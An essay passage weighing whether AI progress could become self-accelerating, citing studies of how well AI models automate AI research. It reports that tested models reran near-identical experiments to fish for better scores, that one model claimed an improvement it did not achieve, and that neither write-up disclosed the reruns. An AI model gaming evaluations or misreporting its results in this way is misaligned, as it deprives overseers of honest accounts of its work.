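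Aaronson also asks what happens when machines can do everything important that people can do, and do it much better. Like Good's definition, his question describes superiority at each ability, so it makes sense even if Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that no single scale can rank minds. Pinker can still say that engineers would have to achieve that superiority one ability at a time, and he gave driving as an example of how hard even one can be.

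### How good is AI at AI research?

The ability that matters most for Chalmers's argument is AI research. Chan and colleagues report that AI wrote over 80 per cent of Anthropic's approved code by May 2026. The share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 per cent in March to 26 per cent in August. But even if a quarter of the work took no time, projects would proceed only a third faster unless the rest sped up too.

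AI has done worse when it has to come up with the ideas. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes a test of whether models could match a recent human invention they had never seen. The invention was a training technique in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialized chips, no internet access and a strong existing method to beat.

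GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but only 15 per cent after adjusting for how much its method slowed training and leaving out improvements that didn't count. It seems to have done this by copying earlier methods. Claude Fable 5's technique brought no improvement, though the model claimed one. Both models repeated nearly identical runs to get a better score by chance, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Neither model's write-up properly disclosed this.

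The training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, probably included the human paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the paper's method without attribution, while Fable 5.1 tried the method and dropped it after some bad results. Neither fully matched the original, so coming up with the idea is evidently not the only difficulty.

Other tests have had similar results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) describes two case studies in which agents tackled the central question of an unpublished paper, and the papers' own authors graded the output. The agents did all of the engineering without help, but the study concluded that agents can't yet do open-ended research of this kind. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reported in November that five models had fallen below the target on 25 research tasks that required them to devise their own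 experiments and ways of measuring success.

These findings don't show that the gap will last. Owen and Bye used only one human invention, and they say recent models do far better than models from a year earlier would have. Chan and colleagues also mention cases in which AI was better than experts at predicting which research ideas would work. But the results suggest that AI research is itself a mixture of abilities. A model can be excellent at writing code, fairly good at choosing between ideas and poor at reporting its own results honestly. "AI research" may therefore be too broad to serve as Chalmers's *G*, because progress in one part needn't bring progress in the rest.

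### If intelligence has many dimensions

The claim about a core would then be false, at least as Soares and Yudkowsky make it, because nothing a system acquired would bring the other abilities with it. Good's argument would fail at the step from better designers to machines that far surpass people at everything. His definition would still hold, but someone would have to show separately for each activity that machines could reach that level.

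Chalmers's argument still holds for any abilities that rise with the one that improves itself. If that ability were programming, the AI might also get better at hacking without becoming more tactful. It could still be dangerous, for example by breaking into a power company's computers. Chan and colleagues think AI might become superhuman in a few areas long before it did so in general, which would give society more time to respond.

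An efficiency explosion needs even less, but it does need AI that can do nearly all of the research, including the parts it is now worst at. If one happened, the many dimensions of intelligence might be less of an obstacle than they seem. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading company's computers could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, if expert-level AI cost about as much to run as today's systems. The company could assign some of them to each weak ability, much as a rich developer now pays for training in one subject after another. They would make quick progress wherever a computer can check the answer, but in biology they might still have to wait for cells to grow.
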